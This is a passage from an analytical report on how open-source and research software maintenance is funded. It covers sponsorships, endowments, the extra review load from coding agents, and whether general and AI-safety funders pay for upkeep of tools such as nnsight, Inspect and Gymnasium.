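These results are not necessarily bad for maintenance, since a maintainer who starts fewer new projects but writes as much code as before may be looking after existing ones. In *Sponsorship Funding in Open-Source Software*, Medappa and Tunc found more directly that sponsorship increased maintenance and left the creation of new software largely unaffected, although creation fell among developers who were more involved in the community. Sponsored developers also asked and answered fewer questions on a separate help site, so a library's users could get more repairs but less advice.

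Other studies show how uneven the money is. *Mapping GitHub Sponsorships* (Hiltz and Ghaleb, 2026) recorded 40,549 accounts that sponsored others, 7,343 that received sponsorship and 1,256 that did both. These figures are far below GitHub's because they come from public data collected over 72 hours, which exclude completed one-off payments. *Who, What, Why and How?* (2021) found that 76.3% of sponsors had sponsored someone only once. *GitHub Sponsors* (2022) found that developers with sponsors were more active than those who had sought sponsors without success, but active developers are also easier for sponsors to notice.

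None of this shows whether sponsorship keeps software maintained. Hiltz and Ghaleb list its effect on project abandonment as a question for future research, and propose following sponsored developers' projects over time to see how long maintenance lasts.

### Endowments

An endowment is meant to remove the need for repeated gifts. The organisation invests donations permanently and makes grants only from the returns. Universities have used this model for centuries, and the Open Source Endowment, a US charity that launched publicly in February 2026, applies it to open-source software.

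Its *Our Mission* page sets a target of earning 6–8% a year and spending 5% of the fund. It reinvests the rest, after running costs. With an assumed payout of 5%, the yearly grant budget is

0.05 × $750,000 = $37,500 for a fund about the size of the present one, and

0.05 × $100 million = $5 million for the fund it hopes to build.

The first amount would employ one maintainer for three months, while the second would employ 33 all year, every year. The endowment needs $3 million to pay one maintainer $150,000 a year permanently.

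The Open Source Endowment aims to reach $100 million in seven years, according to The Daily Perspective's *Silicon Valley's Open Wallet for Open Source* (2026), an AI-written article relaying a report in The Register. It launched with commitments of over $750,000 from more than 60 donors, and would have to double roughly every year to meet that target. By November 2026 it had 117 donors but still only $758,000, so the new donors had added little, unless some of the early commitments were still unpaid.

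An endowment also has to keep up with wages. If it earns 7% and spends 5%, it grows by 2% a year before running costs, so if maintainers' pay rises by 3%, it will pay for slightly less of their time each year. New donations can make up the difference, but then the endowment still needs fundraising.

The Open Source Endowment's grants are small for now. It planned payments of about $5,000 to valuable projects at high risk, and had made four by November. It scores value on factors such as downloads and how many other packages depend on a project, and risk on factors such as the number of active maintainers, known security flaws and existing funding. People who give at least $1,000 a year can advise on this method and will eventually appoint the board. Linuxiac's *Open Source Endowment Launches to Fund Critical FOSS Infrastructure* reports that the fund excludes projects that companies own or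 venture capitalists back, so companies cannot use it to support their own products.

FOSS Force (2026), an open-source news site, called the plan redundant because the Linux Foundation already offered much the same. That is fair if the comparison is about distributing company money. But the Linux Foundation's $12.5 million will run out, while an endowment can keep paying after its donors stop giving. Its payouts would start small, though. If donors had put the same $12.5 million into an endowment, it would pay out $625,000 a year.

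### Whether coding agents reduce the need for paid maintainers

Coding agents, AI systems that can change and test software on their own, might reduce the need for this funding. Adapting a library to a new version of Python is often repetitive work with a clear test of success, so it suits an agent. If repairs become cheap enough, users could also fix their own copies without waiting for a maintainer.

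Companies already sell software repairs that AI helped to make. IBM and Red Hat's service, Lightwell, launched with more than 6,500 repaired packages, many for Java and Python. This is evidence that agents can contribute to maintenance on a large scale. But the companies said that 20,000 engineers would oversee and expand the work, and the number of packages does not measure how many hours the original maintainers saved.

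In the earlier example of 500 research groups, agents could remove the savings from hiring a shared maintainer, but only if the maintainer didn't use them too. If agents cut each group's yearly loss from 20 hours to five, the total would fall from $600,000 to $150,000. That equals the maintainer's original cost, so the groups would save nothing by hiring one. But if agents also cut the maintainer's hours by three quarters, central upkeep would cost $37,500, and one shared repair would again be much cheaper than 500 private ones. Private repairs could also differ, so that two groups with the same data got different results.

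Maintainers' hours may not fall that far, because agents also produce more for them to read. In March 2026, the Linux Foundation described an "unprecedented influx" of security findings, many from automated systems, and said maintainers lacked the means to sort and fix them. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, said in the same announcement that grants alone would not solve the problem. Some of the donors sell AI models that can generate such reports, and Stormy Peters of AWS said the models creating these challenges could also help solve them.

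OSS Funded (2026) reported extra review work for maintainers in several issues between April and June. In June, its examples of strain from AI tools included a pause in accepting vulnerability reports at curl, a widely used program for transferring data. This coverage shows that the problem is common enough to disrupt well-known projects, but does not measure it.

An illustration with invented figures shows how a maintainer could end up busier despite a very capable agent. Suppose that 20 bug reports arrive each week, that checking one takes half an hour, and that ten are real and take two hours each to fix. The maintainer works

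20 × 0.5 + 10 × 2 = 30 hours.

Now suppose that an agent cuts each repair to half an hour, but that other people's agents raise the number of reports to 60, of which 15 are real. The week becomes

60 × 0.5 + 15 × 0.5 = 37.5 hours.

Although repairs are four times faster, the maintainer still works 25% more hours. If the maintainer's agent also halved the time it takes to check a report, the total would drop to 22.5 hours. The savings therefore depend at least as much on how well agents can reject bad reports as on how well they write code. A maintainer who must personally approve every change will still need to be paid for that time, and a company that sends Codex credits instead of money does not pay for it.

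## Whether general research software money reaches AI safety tools

None of the programmes described so far exists to support AI safety research, but safety researchers can still benefit from them in two ways. A programme can fund shared libraries such as NumPy that safety tools depend on, which helps nearly everyone who writes safety software, or it can fund a safety tool directly. The clearest success in direct funding is one large US government grant for an interpretability library and the computing service behind it.

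### What safety tools gain from shared libraries

Gymnasium is an example of a tool that can benefit indirectly from grants to other software. It is a standard Python interface for reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks where an AI agent learns by trial and error. Researchers often run many copies of a task at once to collect experience faster. In *Gymnasium*, Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) compared several ways of doing this on a simple pole-balancing task, and a version written with NumPy ran faster than both of Gymnasium's general-purpose methods. Anyone who trains agents with a NumPy version like this benefits from a grant that keeps NumPy fast and working, even if the funder doesn't know about Gymnasium.

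The value of such a grant to AI safety is better measured by what safety researchers would lose without the repair it funds. If 50 safety groups each lost 20 hours a year to a fault in NumPy, at $60 an hour, the repair would save them $60,000 a year. Crediting them with a share of the grant in proportion to their numbers would be a mistake, because they get the whole repair. If they were 1% of NumPy's users, that method would value a $100,000 repair at only $1,000 to them.

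Money for a shared library doesn't pay to maintain the tools built on it, though. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) reports that the interpretability library nnsight wraps all 217 basic operations that PyTorch, a deep-learning library, performs on arrays of numbers. If PyTorch's developers change one of these operations, nnsight's maintainers may have to update their code to match. Funding that speeds up work on PyTorch can therefore create more work for nnsight's maintainers, who need their own funding to do it.

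### Which programmes would accept a safety tool

The table shows which of three existing tools each programme's published rules would probably exclude, and why. Programme staff might read their own rules differently. A team at Northeastern University in Boston develops nnsight. The evaluation framework Inspect comes from the UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government. Gymnasium belongs to the Farama Foundation, a US charity.

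| Programme | Excluded by field | Excluded by maturity or governance | Excluded by country | Excluded by type of software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NumFOCUS | None | nnsight, perhaps Inspect | None | Perhaps Inspect, as too general |
| Open Source for Science Fund, first call | All three, unless life scientists use them | None | None | None |
| UK Research Software Maintenance Fund | None | None | nnsight and Gymnasium, without a UK lead | None |
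| PESOSE | None | None | Inspect | None, but routine bug-fixing is outside its purpose |
| Sovereign Tech Fund | None | None | None | nnsight, probably Inspect, perhaps Gymnasium |

Only the Open Source for Science Fund excludes safety tools because of their field. Its first call for applications required "demonstrated adoption in the life sciences". An interpretability library could meet that requirement if enough biologists used it to examine models of proteins, but the fund would then be supporting it as a biology tool.

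NumFOCUS bars projects whose leaders all belong to one institution, which would probably exclude nnsight. NDIF, the project behind nnsight, lists nine team members, all at Northeastern. The rule would probably exclude many other safety tools too, since a single laboratory or company often starts them.

The Software Sustainability Institute's *Research Software Maintenance Fund* is open to every field. Its second round required at least one stable release, users beyond the developers' own circle and a benefit to research in the UK. A British research organisation also had to lead the bid. MDAnalysis, whose host is in Texas, met that condition with a project lead at King's College London and a co-lead at NumFOCUS. An American interpretability library could meet it by having a British university lead the bid, but partners in countries such as the United States could receive at most 30% of the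 project's full cost.

Inspect would have had a different problem with the British fund. Unless the AI Security Institute counted as a public research establishment, it could join a bid only as a co-lead, and government co-leads could not claim salaries. A university would have had to lead the bid and employ the maintainers.

PESOSE, the US National Science Foundation's programme for open-source organisations, looks more promising because NSF names AI among the fields it has in mind. Applicants must already have an open-source product, and charities and companies must be American-owned and controlled. A charity's project leader must be an employee who normally lives in the United States, so a charity run entirely by volunteers would have to hire somebody before applying. NSF is particularly interested in AI, but its briefing for applicants has a separate agenda item on protocols for AI agents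 and none on tools for testing them.

The Sovereign Tech Agency prefers to fund widely used components, which puts specialised tools such as nnsight at a disadvantage. Gymnasium has a stronger case than nnsight or Inspect, since several popular libraries for training agents work with its interface. Its maintainers would still have to show that sectors such as industry or health care depend on it. The agency's fund also doesn't pay for work that another public body has funded, which could affect nnsight and Inspect because both have government backing.

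Of the five programmes, only PESOSE and the Sovereign Tech Fund still appear open to new applicants. The £5.8 million British programme is closed, according to the Institute for Research Software's *Research Software Maintenance Fund* page.

### What the award lists show

The Software Sustainability Institute's *RSMF Round 2 Projects* describes all 19 winners of the latest British round, and none is an AI safety tool. DeepSensor, which applies machine learning to environmental data, is probably the closest in subject. The Open Source for Science Fund also named 19 pieces of software when it described what its first grants would achieve. None of them is a safety tool, which is unsurprising given the fund's field.

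The British result is weak evidence of any bias against safety tools. Suppose that 2% of the equally deserving applications came from safety tools. The chance that all 19 grants would go to other software is then

0.98¹⁹ = 0.68,

or about two in three. The list also leaves out unsuccessful applicants, so it cannot show whether safety teams applied and lost or never applied.

Some safety teams may have had little reason to apply. At this stage, each applicant had to review about seven other proposals for a chance at £150,000 or less. Climate modellers and archaeologists could therefore have assessed an interpretability library. They might recognise good testing and documentation, but would find it harder to judge how much safety research depends on the tool. A safety team that can approach a specialist funder may reasonably prefer to do so.

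### The National Deep Inference Fabric and nnsight

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is the clearest case of general research money reaching a tool that safety researchers use. Northeastern University announced in May 2024 that it would lead the project with a $9 million NSF grant. The grant is almost as large as the Open Source for Science Fund's first 18 grants combined.

NDIF addresses the cost of studying large models. A researcher who wants to see how a model represents truth, for example, needs access to its internal computations, which companies' ordinary paid interfaces don't provide. Models with downloadable parameters allow this, but the largest are too big for most laboratories. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, so just holding them requires at least 11 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

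Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers to see how much the cost of computing limits research. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%. Much stronger open models were available for part of that period. The survey doesn't show how many researchers chose weaker models because of computing costs and how many had other reasons, such as easier analysis.

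With nnsight, a researcher can run an experiment on a large model without hosting it:

1. The researcher writes a few lines of Python stating which internal values to read or change.
2. The library turns these instructions into an "intervention graph", a record of the operations and where they connect to the model.
3. It sends the graph to NDIF's servers, which already have the model loaded.
4. The servers run the model with the changes inserted and return only the results that the researcher asked to save.

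In one demonstration, changing three neurons in a smaller Llama model made it complete a sentence with "lie" instead of "truth". Several people can run experiments like this on the same copy of a model, because one user's changes don't alter it for the others. The researchers found that for models larger than about 3 billion parameters, using the remote service was faster than loading and running the model themselves.

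The grant pays for more than software upkeep. HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, a copy of the federal award record, lists three components: the computing service, an open-source library and a national training programme. NDIF's team includes a principal software engineer and two research software engineers. At the $150,000 a year each assumed earlier, these engineers would cost $1.8 million over the four-year award, a fifth of the $9 million. They also build new features and run the service, so maintenance of nnsight probably gets less than $1.8 million.

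NSF also provides computing. The service runs mainly on DeltaAI, an Illinois cluster in NSF's computing portfolio, and also uses the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*. Without this in-kind support, the $9 million would have to cover much more.

NSF's justification for the grant helps to explain why a safety-related tool could win it. In its announcement, NSF presented NDIF as infrastructure for many fields, including medicine, neuroscience and linguistics, and safety was one of several reasons for funding it. The programme director, Eleni Miltsakaki, also linked the project to the White House's executive order on safe and trustworthy AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but HigherGov still listed the award as ongoing in August. The broad scientific case may have made the project less dependent on one administration's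 view of AI safety.

AI safety funders contributed too. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues thank Open Philanthropy, a major safety funder now called Coefficient Giving, for supporting six of the paper's 20 authors, and Manifund, a regranting platform, for supporting another. NSF supported the library and the service. NDIF therefore had mixed funding, like scikit-learn, and might have looked different without the researchers safety money helped pay.

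Other interpretability libraries gain much less from the grant. When researchers use their own computers, nnsight is no faster than its alternatives. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a standard experiment took 0.335 seconds with nnsight and 0.332 with TransformerLens, and two other libraries were only slightly slower. The paper advises researchers who work this way to choose by features and ease of use. NSF funded a shared service and one accompanying library, and according to the award record, no subawards are planned. One of the alternatives, pyvene, can run on top of nnsight and so benefits indirectly, but the grant does not pay TransformerLens's maintainers.

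NDIF could also lose its funding when its NSF award ends on 30 April 2028. By August 2025, NSF had committed $6.2 million of the announced $9 million. Without further money, people could keep using nnsight on their own machines for a while. But the remote service needs operators and computing time to run, so researchers who rely on it for the largest models could lose access immediately.

### The Farama Foundation and Gymnasium

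Gymnasium has far more users than nnsight but no comparable grant. It descends from Gym, which OpenAI released in 2016. According to the Farama Foundation's launch announcement (2022), OpenAI devoted few resources to Gym after the release, and nobody was maintaining it by late 2020. Even installing Gym often failed by early 2021, when OpenAI handed control to a group of outside developers.

The volunteers repaired Gym, wrote its first full documentation website and redesigned parts of the interface. In October 2022 they launched the foundation and released Gymnasium as Gym's successor. The foundation said that volunteers had done all of this work. By then, people had installed Gym more than 43 million times, and over 32,000 projects on GitHub used it.

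One of the design problems shows how neglect can affect research. An episode in a simulated task can end because the agent succeeded or failed, or because time ran out. Gym did not clearly separate these cases, and Gymnasium does. Suppose an agent earns one point per step, and the training program values each later point 1% less than the one before. If the task could have continued indefinitely, the points still to come at the time limit are worth

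1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 100.

If a program treats a time limit as a real ending, it counts the rewards the agent would have earned afterward as zero. The agent then learns from a wrong estimate, and the researcher sees no error message. Safety experiments that compare how agents behave could be wrong for the same reason.

The Farama Foundation asked for money to hire its main developers full-time. Its *Donations* page lists eight major donors: Hugging Face, Google, Comet, Weights & Biases, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, AILive and the game programmer John Carmack. The list does not include OpenAI or any specialist AI safety funder.

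The page doesn't show how much each donor gave, but it lists what donors get in return. For $10,000 a year, they receive public recognition. For $25,000 they can also advertise to the community, and for $50,000 they get priority help with bugs. A donor of $150,000, the assumed cost of a full-time maintainer, may put its name in an employee's job title, for example "Google Maintainer of Gymnasium". If all eight donors gave the $10,000 minimum in the same year, they would provide $80,000, about half the cost of a full-time maintainer.

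Small donations add little. The foundation's GitHub Sponsors page listed nine sponsors in June 2024. Even if all nine had paid the highest listed rate of $200 a month, the total would have been $21,600 a year, enough to pay a maintainer for about seven weeks. In June 2026, one person was giving the foundation $1 a week through Liberapay, another donation site.

The work has continued anyway. The Farama Foundation's *About* page lists 12 core members, more than 800 contributors and over 400 million installations across its libraries. The foundation still asks for donations to fund full-time engineering, four years after its first appeal. Some contributors had university posts or other jobs when they worked on Gymnasium, so their employers may have paid for part of their time even without a grant for the software.

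Farama's funding only partly fits the direct route. Gymnasium is a general tool that safety researchers share with people who train robots or game-playing agents, so its donors had no need to care about safety. This wide use attracts companies that a specialised safety environment could not, but it has not brought Gymnasium's maintainers the steady salaries that NDIF's engineers have until 2028.

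### Schmidt Sciences and the gap between two groups of funders

Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, has funded both research software engineering and AI safety science, so it is well placed to connect the two. For instance, it could pay its software engineers to turn a safety grantee's experimental code into a library that others can use, and then to maintain it. It is unclear whether its two programmes work together in this way.

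Schmidt Sciences takes part in discussions among software funders. The Research Software Alliance's *Research Software Funders Forum* lists it among 48 organisations that have engaged with the forum, along with NSF, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, Wellcome and the Sovereign Tech Fund. These organisations share ways of funding software and the people who maintain it. Coefficient Giving and two smaller AI safety funders, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, are not on the list, although membership is open to any initiative that funds research software.

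## What AI safety funders ask for and what they pay for

Interpretability libraries and evaluation frameworks are clearly within the scope of specialist AI safety funders, so their maintainers don't have to find biologists who use them or a British university to lead the bid. It is less clear whether these funders will pay for upkeep, because their calls for proposals seldom mention it and their public lists often describe a grant in one line.

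Five funders matter most here:

- Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest. It mainly gives away the money of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, and it granted roughly $400 million for AI safety in 2025.
- The Long-Term Future Fund paid for small, early projects, many of them by individuals. Its parent organisation, EA Funds, counts more than 820 grants between 2017 and the fund's closure in August 2026, worth just under $35 million, or about $42,000 each.
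- The Survival and Flourishing Fund runs grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.
- Manifund gives individuals budgets from which they choose grants themselves. It made 234 grants in 2025, worth about $6 million in total.
- The UK AI Security Institute gives grants for outside research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

### Calls for benchmarks and research

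In November 2023 Open Philanthropy asked for benchmarks that test AI agents on realistic tasks. It closed the call in July 2024 after making $25 million in grants, more than 70% of what the Long-Term Future Fund gave to all its projects in nine years. The British and American AI safety institutes used two of the resulting benchmarks, LAB-Bench for biology research and Cybench for computer security, to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

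Open Philanthropy opened a second call in February 2025, with grants of $200,000 to $5 million. Anyone could apply, including people working independently, whom the Open Source for Science Fund turns away. The full text of the call, Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track for the role they are expected to play*, lists three areas: harder benchmarks for dangerous abilities, the science of evaluation, and better access and infrastructure for outside evaluators.

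The infrastructure part of the call invites projects "building on Inspect", an existing framework, and gives three examples: realistic sandboxes (sealed-off computers in which an agent can act), moving good existing evaluations to Inspect, and tools for designing the models that grade answers. Moving an old evaluation to a new framework is adaptive maintenance, so the call offered money for one kind of maintenance. The other two examples add functions. None of the three covers reviewing changes from outside contributors or repairing a test after an AI company alters its interface, and moving 30 evaluations to Inspect would create 30 more pieces of code for somebody to maintain.

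The $200,000 minimum grant was also large for maintenance work. At the $150,000 a year assumed earlier, it would pay a maintainer for 16 months. Someone who needed three months to clear a backlog, at a cost of $37,500, would have had to propose a bigger project.

Applicants with a new benchmark had to show that it was relevant to catastrophic risks, tested agents, measured what it claimed to, was hard enough to stay useful and followed good scientific practice. Compatibility with widely used libraries, preferably Inspect, was only a bonus. The criteria did not include a plan for maintaining the benchmark, although reviewers for the last EOSS round had asked applicants how they would sustain their software.

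Open Philanthropy's other large call that spring, *Request for Proposals* (2025), was for technical research. The foundation expected to spend about $40 million over five months on 21 topics, such as attacks that make models misbehave and probes that detect misbehaviour from a model's internal computations. One topic is benchmarks for comparing interpretability methods, but none covers the software that interpretability researchers work with. The list leaned towards areas that the foundation's evaluators knew, so the foundation did not present it as a ranking of what matters most. It also expected to fund some work outside the list.

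The one good opportunity for maintainers in this call was its general support for existing research organisations outside universities. A non-profit that maintained several libraries could have asked for a budget without presenting its bug-fixing as research. A team that applied for a single project could typically expect funding for six months to two years.

Both calls, now closed, were quick by the standards of research funding. For the evaluations call, Coefficient Giving suggested spending no more than an hour on the first form and expected the full proposal to take two to six hours. For the technical research call, it aimed to decide within about two months of receiving the full proposal. By contrast, applicants to the last EOSS round waited at least seven and a half months for money.

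A third programme, for "capacity-building", accepts applications at any time. Coefficient Giving has used it to pay for training, events, groups and resources such as blogs and videos. It does not intend the programme mainly for direct work such as alignment research or model evaluation. A library that students use to learn interpretability might qualify as a resource, but its maintainer would have to make that case.

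### Funds for projects that are just starting

The Long-Term Future Fund suited lone maintainers better. It gave stipends to individuals and accepted about 19% of applications in the 11 months to March 2024, according to a payout report by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues. The Open Source for Science Fund accepted 4% in 2026.

Its successor, EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, is a worse fit. It offers grants, typically of $10,000 to $150,000, to individuals, new organisations and existing organisations that are starting a new project. A grant at the top of that range would pay a maintainer for a year, but maintaining a six-year-old library is hard to describe as a new project. The terms do mention infrastructure for people who work on AI, and give building up the field as the example. The fund also started with only about $1 million, so one full-time maintainer would use about 15% of that every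 year.

According to *Closing the LTFF*, up to three-quarters of the Long-Term Future Fund's remaining money will pass through Lightcone Commons, a joint programme of several donors. The programme expected to give out $15 million to $25 million in its first round and to hold further rounds about every three months. Individuals and companies can apply. Frequent rounds would help a maintainer whose money is about to run out, although the managers describe the applicants as largely small, early-stage projects.

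Coefficient Giving is also looking for new organisations. Its *Project Tailwind*, from September 2026, is a call for founders of ambitious AI safety initiatives, and the project's home page refers to "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". An abandoned library that dozens of laboratories rely on would arguably qualify, though fixing it requires a patient engineer more than a founder.

| Call | Topics | Size of grant | Length | Work on existing software |
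|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, evaluations (2025) | Harder benchmarks, science of evaluation, access and infrastructure | $200,000–5 million | No maximum stated | Invited, for Inspect |
| Coefficient Giving, technical research (2025) | 21 research topics | $50,000–5 million | Typically up to 2 years for one project | Unmentioned, but possible under general support |
| Transformative AI Fund (2026) | Early projects on advanced AI | Typically $10,000–150,000 | No maximum stated | Unmentioned, and new projects preferred |

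*Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), from Schmidt Sciences, allows slightly longer projects, of one to three years. Even three years is less than half the 7.4 years that scientific infrastructure survived on average in the study by Malviya Thakur and colleagues.

### Funders that work without a list of topics

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round was worth $34.92 million, according to the fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). About 86% went to work on AI. The 89 organisations that shared the money, all classified in *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, received an average of about $392,000 each.

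The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks its advisers, called recommenders, to state how much good each additional dollar would do for every applicant, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Tallinn then decides how much to trust each recommender and can adjust the final amounts.

This method could suit maintenance well. Suppose an organisation with a popular library asks for $400,000. A recommender can value the first $150,000 highly because it keeps the maintainer employed, and the other $250,000 much less because it pays for features few users have requested. A panel that scores whole proposals would find it harder to make that distinction. But the method works only if a recommender knows how much people depend on the library. Tallinn's stated priorities include certifying data centres, liability laws and off-switches for AI, which have little to do with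 maintaining Python libraries.

On Manifund, a maintainer needs to convince only one person with a budget, who may already use the tool. Grants can arrive within days, but they are small. The average in 2025 was about $26,000, which pays for two months of a maintainer's time.

The UK AI Security Institute chose 60 projects for its alignment grants. Its staff helped shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets, and then expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. The institute describes the winners by field, including mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. One winner, LawZero, is designing an AI system that tracks how trustworthy its sources are. These grants are for research, so a software maintainer would be an unusual recipient.

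### A count of 95 grants

Grant lists are better evidence of what funders pay for than calls for proposals, which show what funders hope to receive. The Long-Term Future Fund's lists are among the most detailed. Its payout report covers May 2023 to March 2024, when it paid out 141 grants worth $5.36 million. The report discusses seven of these at length and lists others by date in a table. Those seven and the 88 in the table dated May 2023 to January 2024 make a sample of 95 grants worth $3,184,468.

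A search of the 95 descriptions for "benchmark", "eval", "tool", "software", "infrastructure", "library" and "maintain" produces 16 matches. Five are irrelevant. For example, one grantee studied debate "as a tool" for checking answers, and another evaluated the security of biotechnology. The breakdown of the other 11 below includes any software, even if it has nothing to do with testing AI.

| Purpose, judging by the description | Grants | Sum | Share of the money |
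|---|---|---|---|
| New benchmark or evaluation | 3 | $98,059 | 3% |
| New tool | 5 | $174,061 | 5% |
| Maintenance of an existing tool | 0 | $0 | 0% |
| Unclear | 3 | $184,330 | 6% |
| Everything else | 84 | $2,728,018 | 86% |

No description in the sample is clearly about maintaining an existing tool. By this method, maintenance's share of the money is between zero and 6%, and it reaches 6% only if all the money with an unclear purpose went to maintenance.

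New benchmarks received hardly more funding. Only one of the three grants in that row was for a named benchmark, and it paid $1,500 for computing. The other two supported research on how to evaluate models. This fund mostly paid people to do research, study or change careers, and its largest grant in the sample was a $200,000 stipend for one theorist. Open Philanthropy is the funder that prefers new benchmarks, and its $25 million for them overlapped with the same period.

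In August 2023 the fund gave Bryce Meyer $50,000 to "build and enhance open-source mechanistic interpretability tooling". (Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out which internal steps produce a model's answers.) "Build" suggests a new tool and "enhance" an existing one, and enhancing could mean either faster code or new features. The grant counts as unclear because its description doesn't name a tool or show how much time would go to each kind of work.

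The fund did pay for maintenance outside this sample. Longterm Wiki's *Year-long stipend to work as the primary maintainer of TransformerLens* (2026), a copy of a record in the fund's database, lists $90,000 for Meyer. The stipend was also for "large changes to the code base".

The other borderline case is a grant of $99,330, including $66,000 for stipends, to the non-profit Alignment Ecosystem Development to "build and maintain digital infrastructure for the AI safety ecosystem". The group has built, adopted or maintained about 15 projects, including a map of AI safety organisations and a site that answers newcomers' questions. Some of this work is certainly maintenance, but the grant description combines it with building, and the websites help people find their way around the field rather than test models. Counting the whole grant as maintenance would raise the maintenance row from zero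 to 3%.

The managers' discussion of this grant is a rare record of how safety funders think about infrastructure. One manager strongly supported the grant. Two others who examined it closely thought it fell below the fund's standard, partly because the group might be doing too many things. Oliver Habryka, another manager, was not especially keen on any single project, but argued that good infrastructure work often helps many people in ways that are hard to trace. The grant passed a vote. Zhang and colleagues explain that the fund leans towards approval when one manager is very excited and the rest are neutral. That rule helped an infrastructure grant here, but because few people get very excited about maintaining a library that already works, it probably favours bold new research in general.

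### Upkeep that the count misses

Grantees usually wrote the descriptions when they applied, so the descriptions may not match the work they later did. One of the five "new tool" grants gave Logan Smith $40,000 to create language-model tools that would help alignment researchers with feedback and writing. In discussing the grant, Zhang and colleagues instead praise Smith's team for using sparse autoencoders, small networks that split a model's internal activity into simpler parts, to find directions that people could interpret. The table also wouldn't show maintenance done under other kinds of grants. If a researcher on a six-month stipend spent one month repairing a shared library, the grant would appear under "everything else".

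Private grants are missing altogether. In those 11 months, 13 grantees, whose grants totaled $529,819 (about 10% of the money), asked the fund not to report their grants publicly. The previous report, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), counted 52 such grantees among 327, with $1.41 million of the $12.16 million granted. There is no reason to think these grants were for software in particular, but nobody outside the fund can check. The newer report also lists 25 other grantees anonymously, so readers can't look up what they went on to produce.

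Larger funders' descriptions can be even less informative. In one sentence, Open Philanthropy describes a two-year grant of $737,000 to a group led by Atticus Geiger for interpretability research, open-source course materials and a mentoring programme. Some of that money could easily pay someone to maintain the group's research code. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists a purpose for each grant, but some entries in Longterm Wiki's copy of the list, such as "General support of Algorithm Design", don't show whether the money is for new work or maintenance.

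General support is probably the biggest gap in the count. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025 from funders including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the AI Safety Fund, which a group of AI companies supports. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists four uses for the money, none of which is software upkeep: growing from 15 to more than 30 researchers, starting a technical governance team, training at least 20 fellows a year and holding more workshops.

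It would be surprising if none of the money paid for upkeep, since 30 researchers who run experiments on AI models need working code. Suppose that each spends two hours of a 40-hour week repairing software that the whole team shares. That is 5% of 30 salaries, or 1.5 full-time posts. At $150,000 each, the yearly cost would be

1.5 × $150,000 = $225,000,

which is more than all the unclear grants in the count put together. The figure is invented, but even a small fraction of a research organisation's time can outweigh every visible maintenance grant.

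Money of this kind lets a researcher fix a fault on the day it appears, without a proposal. It can also support long-term positions, as FAR.AI wants its new funding to do. But no funder has asked for the upkeep and no report has to mention it, so an organisation under pressure to publish can cut it first. The organisation will also repair what its own researchers use, which helps outsiders only if they need the same thing.

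### Reasons to prefer new work

A serious argument for funding new benchmarks is that old ones stop being useful. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so highly that it no longer separates them or shows whether they are improving. The LAB-Bench biology test was partly saturated by early 2025, when a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched or beat human experts in two of its five categories. Models scored below 2% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, when it first came out. OpenAI's o3 soon reached 25%, and Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) puts the best score in September 2026 at 94%. If a funder had paid in 2024 for five years of upkeep on such a test, about three of those years would come after the best scores were nearly perfect.

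Research methods go out of date as well. The Long-Term Future Fund made several grants for sparse autoencoders in 2023. By early 2025, sparse autoencoders had become the most widely studied way of finding what a model represents internally, and Open Philanthropy was asking for proposals that went beyond them. Software built for one technique can lose its users in a couple of years, even if it is well maintained.

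The argument from added effect matters most to small funds, which try to spend each dollar where it will change the most and so avoid projects that somebody else would have paid for. EA Funds expects most of its early-stage grants to achieve little and a few to achieve a great deal. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fund divides $150,000 among ten new projects. Nine fail, and the tenth produces a tool that saves its users $200,000 a year for five years, or $1 million in all. That is a return of $6.67 per dollar spent. In the earlier example of 500 research groups, the same $150,000 paid for a maintainer who saved them $600,000, or $4 per dollar. The maintenance grant therefore returns less than the new projects, and if there was also an even chance that another funder would have hired the maintainer anyway, its expected benefit falls to $2 per dollar.

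The Long-Term Future Fund raised its standard for mechanistic interpretability grants because other funders and employers had become interested in the field. The higher standard makes sense for research projects, which compete for the same money, but it can hurt shared tools, whose maintainers receive more bug reports as the field attracts more researchers.

### Replies to the case for new work

Saturation affects the questions in a test much more than the software that runs it. When a benchmark for Inspect becomes too easy, researchers write a harder one and run it on Inspect. The evaluations call depends on this because it encourages applicants to build new benchmarks with that framework. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the detailed guide to the 21 technical topics, also suggests making a more realistic version of AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks, especially if it uses Inspect.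 Each benchmark funded on these terms makes a fault in the framework more expensive. If 20 teams build on it and each loses a week to the same broken release, the funder has paid for 20 weeks of lost work.

The calculation that favoured new projects also assumes that the successful tool keeps working for five years. If it breaks after two because nobody maintains it, it saves its users only $400,000, or $2.67 per dollar spent, and paying a maintainer becomes the better use of money, at $4 saved per dollar. A fund that supports only new projects therefore relies on another funder to maintain its most successful tools.

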